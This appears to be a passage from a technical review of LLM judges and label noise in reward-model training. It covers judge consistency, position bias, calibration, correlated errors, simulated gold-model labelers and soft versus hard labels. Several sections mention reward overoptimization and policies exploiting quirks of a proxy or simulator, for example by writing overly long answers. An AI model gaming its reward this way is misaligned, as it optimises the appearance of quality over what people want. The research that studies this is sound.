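Close contests are probably more common in training data than on leaderboards, because the two answers often come from the same model or from similar ones. In Ayyagari's pilot study, which compared two related Gemini models, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%, over twenty times its rate in the full Arena-Hard run, where each chatbot faced an old version of GPT-4. (The pilot also extracted verdicts from free text instead of a fixed format, which may account for some of the difference.)

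At higher temperatures, consistency varies by judge. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate near 14% for two small OpenAI models at temperature 1. Many of its 29 tasks had a flip rate of zero, while one reached 56%.

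*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), on the other hand, found that temperature had almost no effect. The difficulty of the pair mattered far more for a small Qwen3 judge, whose score for instability within a pair stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 on easy pairs and at 0.38 on hard pairs, whether the temperature was 0.1 or 0.9.

### Swapping the two answers

Repeating a comparison exactly keeps the answers in the same order, even though that order is arbitrary. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers, all at temperature 0, and ran 16 of them three to five times per pair in both orders, with caching off. On their measure of self-agreement, where 1 is perfect, the average was 0.94 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

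Swapping the order of the answers changed more verdicts. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o-mini changed 38% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench.

A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, 0.992, but the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of only 0.2 points. This gap is a rough measure of position bias. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of 5.7 points, which without ties would require at least 11% of its verdicts to change when the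 answers were swapped, but Norman and colleagues report 7.7%. Ties could explain the difference, since each one lowers the first answer's share of wins.

To see what order effects do to a dataset, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks answer A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability when A comes second. If the order is random, the variance of the label is

average of p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)² / 4.

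Rerunning the judge in a single order measures only the first term. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25, the variance of a coin toss. If a judge changes 17% of its verdicts after a swap but always repeats its verdict when the order stays the same, its average variance is 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.04. That is more than the 0.025 from rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro, though on a different benchmark.

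The judge's preference for a position is hidden noise, because the reward model scores each answer separately and never receives the order, so it cannot learn that preference. When the order is unrelated to the content, the preference gives similar pairs opposite labels, and those contradictions help keep the margins finite. If a pipeline always puts the stronger model's answer first, however, the preference becomes labeler error, because the reward model can learn that model's style.

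Developers often have the AI labeler judge each pair in both orders. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had GPT-3.5 score the answers twice and averaged the scores. Another option is to discard the pairs on which the verdict changes. This removes position bias, but it also removes many close comparisons, and with them most of the contradictions.

### Agreement with people

On MT-Bench pairs where people named a winner, Norman and colleagues' 21 judges picked the same answer 79 to 85% of the time. How good that is depends on how often people agree with each other, but a judge can exceed the human rate without being better informed than the average person. If a share q of people prefer the more popular answer, a judge that always picks that answer agrees with a random person with probability q, while two random people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 0.7, the judge agrees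 with a random person 70% of the time, and two random people agree 58% of the time.

The same formulas give a lower limit for how often two people agree. A judge with a fixed verdict on each pair can't match randomly chosen human votes more often than the average share of people in the majority. If a judge reaches 85%, that share must be at least 85%, so two people would agree at least 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. At this lower limit, the judge always picks the majority's answer, and its mismatches come only from disagreement among people. If people are instead unanimous on every pair, they always agree with each other and the judge is wrong on 15% of pairs. These cases can't be distinguished with only one human vote per pair.

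Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges and prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported raw agreement with people on MT-Bench is 85%, but its κ is only 0.51. Correcting for chance agreement cannot explain a gap that large. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.77, and a κ of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement. The likely reason is that the 85% excludes the pairs that people called ties and the κ includes them. If so, and if a third of the pairs are ties, the judge recognized only about a third of the ties. That would be a problem for calibration, because a reward model should give tied pairs a probability near 50%.

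Agreement with correctness labels on JudgeBench roughly doubled between GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (released in March 2026), from κ = 0.31 to 0.61, while agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.457. Both models may be near a limit set by people's disagreement with one another, or they may share a bias that greater ability does not remove.

Agreement also varies widely by task. In 2024, Li and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's labels against people on 500 pairs per category. The labels were right on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for math and 48% for multiple choice, where the judge tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones. Comparing the final answers with a solution key raised accuracy to 80% for math and 82% for multiple choice. Current judges are far better at math, but they still do worse on preferences. *Calibrating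 LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that the open model Qwen 32B judged 96% of math pairs correctly but matched the human vote on only 67% of preference pairs.

### Four ways to measure a judge's confidence

A judge that agrees with people 67% of the time would still be a useful labeler if its confidence indicated which verdicts were likely to be wrong. Researchers obtain that confidence in four ways.

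The confidence measure that takes the least compute is the probability of the verdict token, which Constitutional AI used to make soft labels. It suits judges that answer immediately, but Lambert notes that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before they choose. Once a judge has written that A is the more accurate answer, "A" is likely to be the next token even if the choice was close. Radharapu and colleagues tested how well a confidence score based on token probabilities separates right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench. Across seven judges, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, ranged from 44 to 64%. Guessing gives 50%.

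Verbal confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the judge gives with its verdict. With repeated sampling, the developer runs the judge several times at a nonzero temperature and uses the share of runs that favor the winning answer as the confidence score. Radharapu and colleagues got the best results from ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature 0 gave the worst calibration, as one would expect, because the judge then gives nearly the same verdict every time and so appears almost certain about everything.

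A linear probe predicts whether a judge's verdict matches the label, using the judge's internal activations instead of its output. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a language model computes to represent each token. The probe is a weighted sum of the last token's activations in a middle layer. Radharapu and colleagues fitted the weights on 4,000 labeled pairs, half with human votes and half with verifiable answers. They minimized the Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The method leaves the judge unchanged and needs only one run per pair.

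They compared verbal confidence, repeated sampling and the probe on eight judges. The table gives the results for six of the judges on human preferences from the Arena platform. "J1" marks versions fine-tuned for judging.

| Judge | Agreement with human votes | ECE, verbal | ECE, repeated sampling | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 58% | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 61% | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 |
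| Llama 70B | 66% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 67% | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| Qwen 32B | 67% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 66% | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

These numbers use human votes as the reference, so they are directly relevant to soft labels. J1 Llama 8B agrees with the human vote on about 61% of pairs. If its calibration error of 0.310 is all overconfidence, its average confidence under repeated sampling is above 90%. Repeated sampling produces much better calibrated confidence for the Qwen judges, and on JudgeBench it even makes them underconfident. A developer therefore cannot assume that 9 votes out of 10 is equally reliable from any two judges.

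The probe is the best calibrated method on four of the six judges and close behind on the other two. However, it was trained on 2,000 human votes, while the other methods used none, so it partly amounts to recalibrating a judge with human labels. The probe is also not very informative, despite its good calibration. Its AUROC on JudgeBench ranged from 52 to 71%, and at 52%, the figure for Llama 8B, it could do little more than report the judge's average accuracy for every pair.

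That average doesn't hold on easier data. On RewardBench, where the six judges are right on 74 to 94% of pairs, the probe's ECE was 0.07 to 0.19, against 0.01 to 0.08 for verbal confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' accuracy. When most verdicts are right, high stated confidence happens to match accuracy, and a probe trained on harder pairs is too cautious.

There is less evidence on commercial judges. Norman and colleagues left calibration out of their study because most providers do not expose token probabilities. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, included some commercial models but tested a different task. The models rated single texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness, and a rating counted as correct if it fell within a set distance, such as 10 points, of the human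 rating. On the full data, GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest rank correlation with people's, at 0.605. Its verbal confidence had an ECE of 0.466, and its confidence from repeated sampling, tested on a smaller sample, was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.654. Its ratings varied little from run to run and were often wrong.

Token probabilities looked better calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.2 for four open models. This may be partly luck, since the probability of writing exactly "72" is not the probability of being within 10 points of a human rating. Wang and colleagues reduced the error to a few hundredths by rescaling the confidences on labeled data. But most of the rescaling methods did this by moving all the confidences close to the average accuracy, so they could no longer be used to identify doubtful ratings.

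### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

If a single judge's confidence is unreliable, a developer can ask several judges and treat their disagreement as a sign of doubt. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a bank of ten. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

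n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. For ten judges it gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which is the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. With unlimited judges it would level off at 1 / 0.21, or 4.8.

A correlation of 0.21 between judges' errors makes unanimous verdicts much less reliable. Suppose each of ten judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.21, it would be wrong about once in 150 under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated votes. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

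Some of this correlation may come from the human labels. If two judges always pick the more popular answer and are compared with one random person's vote per pair, both will count as wrong on exactly the pairs where that person was in the minority. Their errors will correlate perfectly even though both always identify the majority's choice. Questions with a known correct answer avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for models that were individually more accurate. Choosing the most accurate judges for a panel therefore tends to make the panel less varied.

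Different types of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with dedicated decision models on grading against written criteria. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision models. Disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this gap on close pairs.

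A second judge still provides information that rerunning the first one does not. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for all the judges that evaluated them. Even weak judges can be worth keeping on the panel if a developer has some labeled pairs. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) found that weak judges' disagreements improve probability estimates after recalibration.

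### How much of the rule holds

"Low noise" is accurate for most judges at temperature 0 with the answers in a fixed order, where flip rates range from a fraction of a percent to about 10%. A random order or a higher temperature can add considerably more noise, mostly on difficult pairs. Noise does less harm there than on other pairs if people also disagree about the difficult ones, but none of these measurements tests whether they do. Rounding errors or answer order may also change a judge's label on pairs where people almost all agree.

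"High bias" is easiest to demonstrate where a correct answer exists, as with GPT-3.5's labels on math and multiple choice. For preferences, the usual example is favoring long answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, because even a fair judge would show some correlation if longer answers were better on average, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from their single prompt. The rubric judges are a clearer case of bias, since they tended to give lower grades than the human raters. To measure a judge's bias about preferences, researchers would need enough human votes on each pair to tell whether the judge disagrees with most people or only with a single voter.

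## Simulated labelers: experiments that set the label noise

An existing AI judge has a fixed mix of noise and bias, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects a reward model trained on its labels. Researchers can set the noise themselves by having a gold reward model, whose scores count as the true preferences, label the training pairs for a smaller reward model, the proxy. The gold model can score any answer at little cost and gives an exact preference probability for every pair, which human data with one vote per pair does not provide.

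### Rules for turning scores into labels

Deterministic labels always name the answer with the higher gold score. Flipped labels start out the same, but the researcher then reverses a fixed share of them at random. For sampled labels, the researcher draws the winner from the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T).

T sets the label noise and is unrelated to the temperature at which a language model samples tokens. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying by the rationality parameter β = 1/T. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a pair that gets the correct label 90% of the time at T = 1 gets it 75% of the time at T = 2. In that paper's test, which used a small grid world instead of a language model, raising T from 1 to 1.1 didn't affect the method's performance, but doubling T hurt it.

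The table shows how often each rule picks the answer with the higher gold score. Coste and colleagues used the 25% share of flipped labels in a test of policy optimization.

| Gold margin | Deterministic | 25% flipped | Sampled, T = 1 | Sampled, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 95% | 82% |

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns the gold model's own margins only from labels sampled with T = 1. Deterministic labels push the margins toward infinity. Flipped labels keep them finite, but no reward function can match the flip rate on every pair. Suppose the gold model ranks three answers A, B and C in that order, and the researcher flips 25% of the labels. To match the labels, each of the three pairs would need a margin of logit(0.75), or about 1.1, but the margin of A over C has to equal the sum of the other two.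 If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A a 68% chance against B and an 82% chance against C, although the labels favor A 75% of the time in both cases.

Flipping does much less harm to the ranking, because the better answer is still labeled as preferred most of the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences. With half the training labels replaced by arbitrary ones, its model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench and 0.629 on RM-Bench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. With all the labels replaced, it scored 0.532 and 0.452, about what guessing would give. Replacing half of a set of two-way labels with random ones reverses only a quarter of the set, so "50% noise" can mean very different things in different papers.

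The share of wrong labels under the sampling rule depends on the pairs as well as the labeler. Sun and colleagues write the chance of a correct label as σ(β × reward gap) and average it over normally distributed rewards. When β times the reward gap between two answers has a variance of 1, about 67% of labels are correct. This rises to 73% for a variance of 2, 78% for 4, and 84% for 10. (They state these variances for the reward of a single answer, but integrating their formula numerically gives these percentages when the variances are those of the gap.) The same labeler therefore looks more reliable when the answers differ more. Sun and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing answers to different prompts widens the average gap, which raises the share of correct labels.

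Sampled labels with a low T most closely match those of a real AI judge at temperature 0, whose inconsistent verdicts cluster on close or difficult pairs. Flipped labels match poorly because they are as noisy on obvious choices as on close ones.

### A gold model without noise

Later studies still borrow the setup of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early project that trained GPT-3 on human feedback. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held out 10% of them. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

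All the labels were deterministic. Gao and colleagues had also tried sampled labels, but mention in a footnote that the results were noisier. This is plausible, because for a pair with a 70% preference, one deterministic label identifies the better answer, while a majority vote needs 15 sampled labels to do so with 95% reliability. They thus chose noise-free labels to get a cleaner measurement, and do not claim that real labels are noise-free.

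They also call the labels "miscalibrated" because the labels leave out how confident the gold model was. To correct the proxies' probabilities, they multiplied each proxy's margins by a single constant, chosen to minimize the cross-entropy loss on a validation set of soft labels. This is temperature scaling, a standard method for calibrating classifiers.

Multiplying every margin by one constant can correct a proxy's average confidence but not the differences between pairs. Suppose a proxy has learned a margin of 4 on two pairs for which the gold model's probabilities are 60% and 90%. The best constant is 0.27, which turns both predictions into 75%. In practice a proxy probably keeps part of the difference, since labels on close pairs are harder to fit with a simple rule. The correction also needs soft labels from the source treated as the truth. The gold model provides these in the simulation,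 but a developer who wants calibration to people would need human votes.

Gao and colleagues applied the correction only after the experiments had finished. They note that it has no effect on best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, and probably none on their reinforcement learning, because their optimizer is insensitive to the scale of the loss. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model used only to pick the best answer can be any increasing function of the true reward, since only the order matters. This argument does not extend to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight τ. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in all but one group of runs.

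Their main finding was that optimizing against the proxy first raises the gold score and then, if it goes on long enough, lowers it. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score after best-of-n sampling follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (this β is not the labeler's rationality). The score peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with log d in place of the last d fits better. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold scores.

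The labels in these experiments were correct by definition and had no noise. A proxy with limited data and capacity is therefore enough to cause overoptimization, even without noisy labels or a biased labeler.

Gao and colleagues discuss a simple model of how errors in the proxy reduce the benefit of optimization. If the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, then an answer that scores 1 point above average on the proxy is, on average, better by

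Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points on the gold scale. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. Under this model, however, the gold score never stops rising, so it cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data, for which the proxy's scores no longer track the gold scores. An uncertainty estimate would have to be large for exactly those answers to be of any help.

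In one of their smaller tests, Gao and colleagues found that training for four passes over the data instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. This is consistent with the extra passes having mainly inflated the margins without changing the ranking, but they did not report the margins.

### Adding noise to a scaling law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gold score depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and test it with both deterministic and sampled labels. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a small Qwen3 chatbot to write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then split the answers into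 300,000 pairs.

The formula comes from a simple selection problem. After M comparisons, a policy can know something about at most 2M answers, the ones that appeared in the data. If the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of 2M answers is on average no more than s√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues combine this with a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference. Up to constants, the achievable gain is

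√(min(log M, K)),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference brings no benefit, because the data do not contain enough information to use it.

The upper limit is the same for deterministic and sampled labels, since noise cannot tell the policy anything about answers outside the data. To prove that a policy can come close to the limit even with noise, Aouad and colleagues compare every answer in a set with every other and rank the answers by their share of wins. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so the noise averages out as the set grows. (Their experiment was less favorable, because each answer appeared in only one pair. Any averaging had to happen through the parameters that the reward model shares across pairs.)

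For the noisy runs, they drew each label once from the Bradley-Terry model and kept it throughout training. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The gold model therefore gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of about 66%, so the two answers in a typical pair scored close together, as expected when the same chatbot writes both. The starting weights, the order of the comparisons and the test answers were the same with and without noise.

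They trained ten proxies in each setting, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each. With deterministic labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these scores for the smallest proxy and 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. With sampled labels, it explained 95.1% and 96.3%. For the smallest proxy with sampled labels, log M explained slightly more, 95.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. An idealized form of reinforcement learning gave similar results. They did not train the largest proxy on sampled labels.

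So the trend held, with more scatter around it. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise before the formula fits as well as it does with clean labels. The fit percentages describe the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced gold reward at a given amount of data. The shape is discouraging with either kind of label, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

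These experiments provide little evidence about calibration. Best-of-n sampling does not depend on the scale of the rewards, and Aouad and colleagues divide each proxy's scores by their standard deviation before plotting them. The plots would look the same even if the deterministic labels inflated the margins by a factor of five. Their experiment already included everything needed for a more direct test, which would compare σ(margin) with the gold model's probability on held-out pairs, separately for proxies trained on deterministic labels and those trained on sampled ones.

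### Does ensemble disagreement predict error?

Gleave and Irving (2022) examined uncertainty directly in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Their training data was about 93,000 human comparisons between short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. To build an ensemble, they copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a randomly initialized last layer, and trained all of its weights on a random half of the data.

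They first tested these ensembles on the human labels. The averaged predictions were well calibrated. When the ensemble was 70% confident, for example, it matched the human choice about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with larger models and more data. Each label recorded only a winner, so hard labels alone do not ruin calibration when they come from people who disagree about similar pairs, as the theory would suggest.

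Good calibration of this kind concerns total uncertainty, but an ensemble is supposed to separate out the epistemic part. Gleave and Irving tested this with active learning, which uses the model to choose which pairs to label. They used a 417-million-parameter model to choose 4,096 pairs in total, each time taking the pair that looked most informative from 16 drawn at random. One method chose pairs with predictions closest to 50%. Another chose pairs on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and a third, Thompson sampling, picked an ensemble member at random and followed its preferences. None did significantly better than choosing pairs at random.

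Such a result could occur because the estimates of epistemic uncertainty are bad, because the rule for using them is bad, or because all pairs are about equally informative. To isolate the first possibility, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a simulated labeler, a reward model trained on the full set of human comparisons. They sampled labels from its probabilities and trained new ensembles on part of the data. The aleatoric uncertainty was then known exactly, so any gap between an ensemble's prediction and the labeler's probability was the ensemble's error. They measured that gap with the KL divergence and checked whether it was larger where the ensemble's members disagreed more.

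Disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. By Gleave and Irving's calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on a different random sample of the data helped a little at most, by an amount within the margin of error.

They suspect that the members are too similar because they all start from the same pretrained model. If so, the members make the same mistakes, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. Correlated errors cause the same problem in a panel of AI judges, but here it arises inside the reward model.

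The labels in this test were sampled at a realistic noise level, so noise-free labels cannot have caused the poor uncertainty estimates. Gleave and Irving did not repeat the test with deterministic labels, which could show whether noise-free labels make the estimates even worse. Their results also come from a single task, summarization, and from models that are tiny by current standards.

### Simulated raters with better results

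Two later studies from Google DeepMind report large gains from uncertainty estimates. In one, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), the simulated rater is a reward model built on Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. For each pair of responses, it computes a Bradley-Terry probability and samples the label from it. On held-out human comparisons, it picked the person's choice about 75% of the time.

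The proxy used a much smaller language model, Gemini Nano, with fixed weights. An ensemble of ten small neural networks took Nano's representation of an answer as input, and each network produced a reward. A term in the loss pulled each network toward its own random starting point, which kept the ten from becoming too similar. For every prompt, Nano wrote 100 answers, and the system chose two to show the simulated rater.

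The best method was double Thompson sampling. It picks a network at random and takes the answer that network scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different second answer. With this method, Dwaracherla and colleagues matched the performance of 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons using about a tenth as many labels. Choosing the pair on which the networks disagreed most worked well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it uses labels on answers that are uncertain but unlikely to be the best.

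They also checked the uncertainty estimates using the log loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the labels that occur. The ensemble and a single network had similar losses on labels taken one at a time, but the ensemble had a much lower loss on labels taken together. Suppose, for example, that half the networks give response A a 95% chance of winning and half give it 45%. The average is 70%, so for one label the ensemble's prediction is the same as that of a single network that outputs 70%. For two labels on the same pair, the single network gives A a 0.7² = 49% chance of winning twice, while the ensemble gives it (0.95² + 0.45²)/2, or 55%. The ensemble's figure is higher because a first win for A is evidence that the networks giving 95% are right. An ordinary calibration test would not detect this difference, because it scores labels one at a time.

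Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, use a larger simulator, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same sampling rule. They train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together as labels arrive. The ensemble has 100 members. For each prompt, the system takes 16 answers and shows the simulated rater the two on which the members' predicted preferences vary most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard offline training on 200,000 labels.

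Only part of that tenfold gain is due to the uncertainty estimates. The offline baseline also lacked continual updates and the small positive constant that Asghari and colleagues added to the training signal to stop performance from collapsing. Their intermediate version, with both of these but no uncertainty estimates, did much better than the baseline. The thousandfold gain the paper gives for one million labels is extrapolated from fitted curves.

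Several differences could explain the contrast with Gleave and Irving. Their active learner had to choose from a fixed pool of pairs, which they warn may understate the benefit of active learning, whereas the DeepMind systems could choose among many freshly written answers. The DeepMind ensembles also had explicit terms or components to keep their members different. Finally, Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on all pairs, while a system that only has to find good answers can ignore most of the comparisons between bad ones.

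It is less clear whether the gains would carry over to AI labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues intended their simulator to represent a pool of human raters. When it labeled the same pair twice, the labels differed 38% of the time on average, compared with about 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge at temperature 0. An ensemble trained on a real AI judge's labels would therefore face much less noise than either simulator produced. Learning the judge's preferences should then take fewer labels, but the fitted probabilities would be further from human preference probabilities.

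### What a gold model leaves out

In all of these simulations, the gold model both provides the labels and stands in for people, so the labeler error is zero and only the estimation error remains. A proxy that is calibrated to its labeler is therefore also calibrated to the simulated people. These designs isolate noise well, but they cannot show what happens when a labeler is consistently wrong.

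The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their setup captures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that learns to overrate them too counts as accurate, and the gold score rises as the policy writes longer answers. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they had seen policies produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

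Evaluation has the same limitation. Asghari and colleagues use one simulator both to label the training pairs and to calculate how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. Any quirk of the simulator that the trained model learns to exploit would count as an improvement.

A gold model may also be easier to imitate than people are. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not transfer to real labels because reward models tend to resemble one another, and their gold model and proxies were all versions of GPT-3. Aouad and colleagues used models from different families, and the DeepMind teams made their simulators much larger than the proxies so that the simulated choices would be harder to predict. Ease of imitation affects calibration because deterministic labels inflate the margins most when the proxy can represent the gold model's rule exactly.

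Even the noise in sampled labels depends on the gold model, because at T = 1 the spread of its scores determines how many labels are wrong. If training inflated the gold model's margins, the labels will contain too little noise, and a proxy that reproduces the gold model's probabilities perfectly will be overconfident about human preferences. Gleave and Irving have the best evidence against such inflation, because their reward models trained on all the human comparisons were well calibrated to human labels. The 75% accuracy of the 2024 DeepMind simulator does not show whether its margins are inflated, since accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

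Researchers could adjust labeler error just as they adjust noise by using two gold models, one to label the pairs and another to stand in for people. They would then know the difference between the two models' margins for every pair and could check whether a proxy's uncertainty estimate covers it.

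## Comparisons of hard, soft, clamped and smoothed labels

In simulations, researchers set label noise through the rule that turns gold scores into labels. A developer with a real AI judge has less control over the noise, but can still choose how to record the judge's verdicts. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.95, the label can be a win for A, 0.95, or a probability closer to 0.5, such as 0.6. This choice affects the reward model's calibration even when the judge, the pairs and the winners stay the same.

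### The margin that fits each label

For a pair whose label gives A the probability q, the cross-entropy loss is

L(m) = −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(m)).

Its slope, σ(m) − q, is zero where σ(m) = q, so the best margin is

m = logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q)).

The reward difference that minimizes the cross-entropy loss on a pair of responses is infinite for a hard label and finite for any label q between 0 and 1. Label smoothing moves every hard label toward 0.5 by a fixed amount, so the winner might get 0.9 instead of 1. Clamping starts from soft labels and moves any label outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range.

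The table shows the largest margin that each format allows. The last column applies that margin to the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces both answers equally often.

| Label format | Highest target | Largest margin | Policy's probability of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.7% |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.8 | 1.39 | one in a million |
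| Smoothed to 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | one in 3.5 billion |
| Hard | 1 | unlimited | 0 |

These limits hold for a pair that the reward model can fit independently of other pairs. Margins on other pairs can be larger because reward differences add. If the labels prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.6, the margin of A over C is 0.81, which corresponds to a preference probability of 69%. The cap also doesn't guarantee any limit on margins for answers unlike those in the training data.

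Smoothing is also closely related to the label flipping in the simulations. A label of 0.9 gives the same loss, on average, as a hard label that the researcher flips 10% of the time. Smoothed labels therefore have the same fault as flipped ones, since no reward function can give the labeled winner of every pair a probability of exactly 90%.

The best constant target for label smoothing is the rate at which the labels match the reference. If a judge's choice agrees with a random person's vote on 67% of pairs, as Qwen 32B's did on Arena data, a target of 0.67 makes the reward model's average confidence about right. However, this target assigns the same probability to pairs where the responses are close and pairs where one is obviously better.

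### Constitutional AI's labels

The best-known comparison of these formats is in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. The assistant wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a language model the rest. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, then chose between the two answers in a multiple-choice question. Its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled to sum to 1, became the soft label. The training data for a single reward model combined these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

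Each question contained one principle for choosing the better answer, such as preferring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Bai and colleagues drew the principle at random from a list of 16 and found that this made the reward model notably more robust than using the same principle for every question. They call this ensembling, but each pair had only one label, under one principle, so any averaging happened inside the reward model. Changing the principle probably also gave some similar pairs opposite labels, and these contradictions help keep margins finite.

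Soft labels led to "much better results" than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the soft labels were already fairly well calibrated. On test questions they had written themselves, the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably close to how often its choice matched their own ranking of each pair of answers. This check doesn't show whether a label of 0.7 corresponds to a 70–30 split among people.

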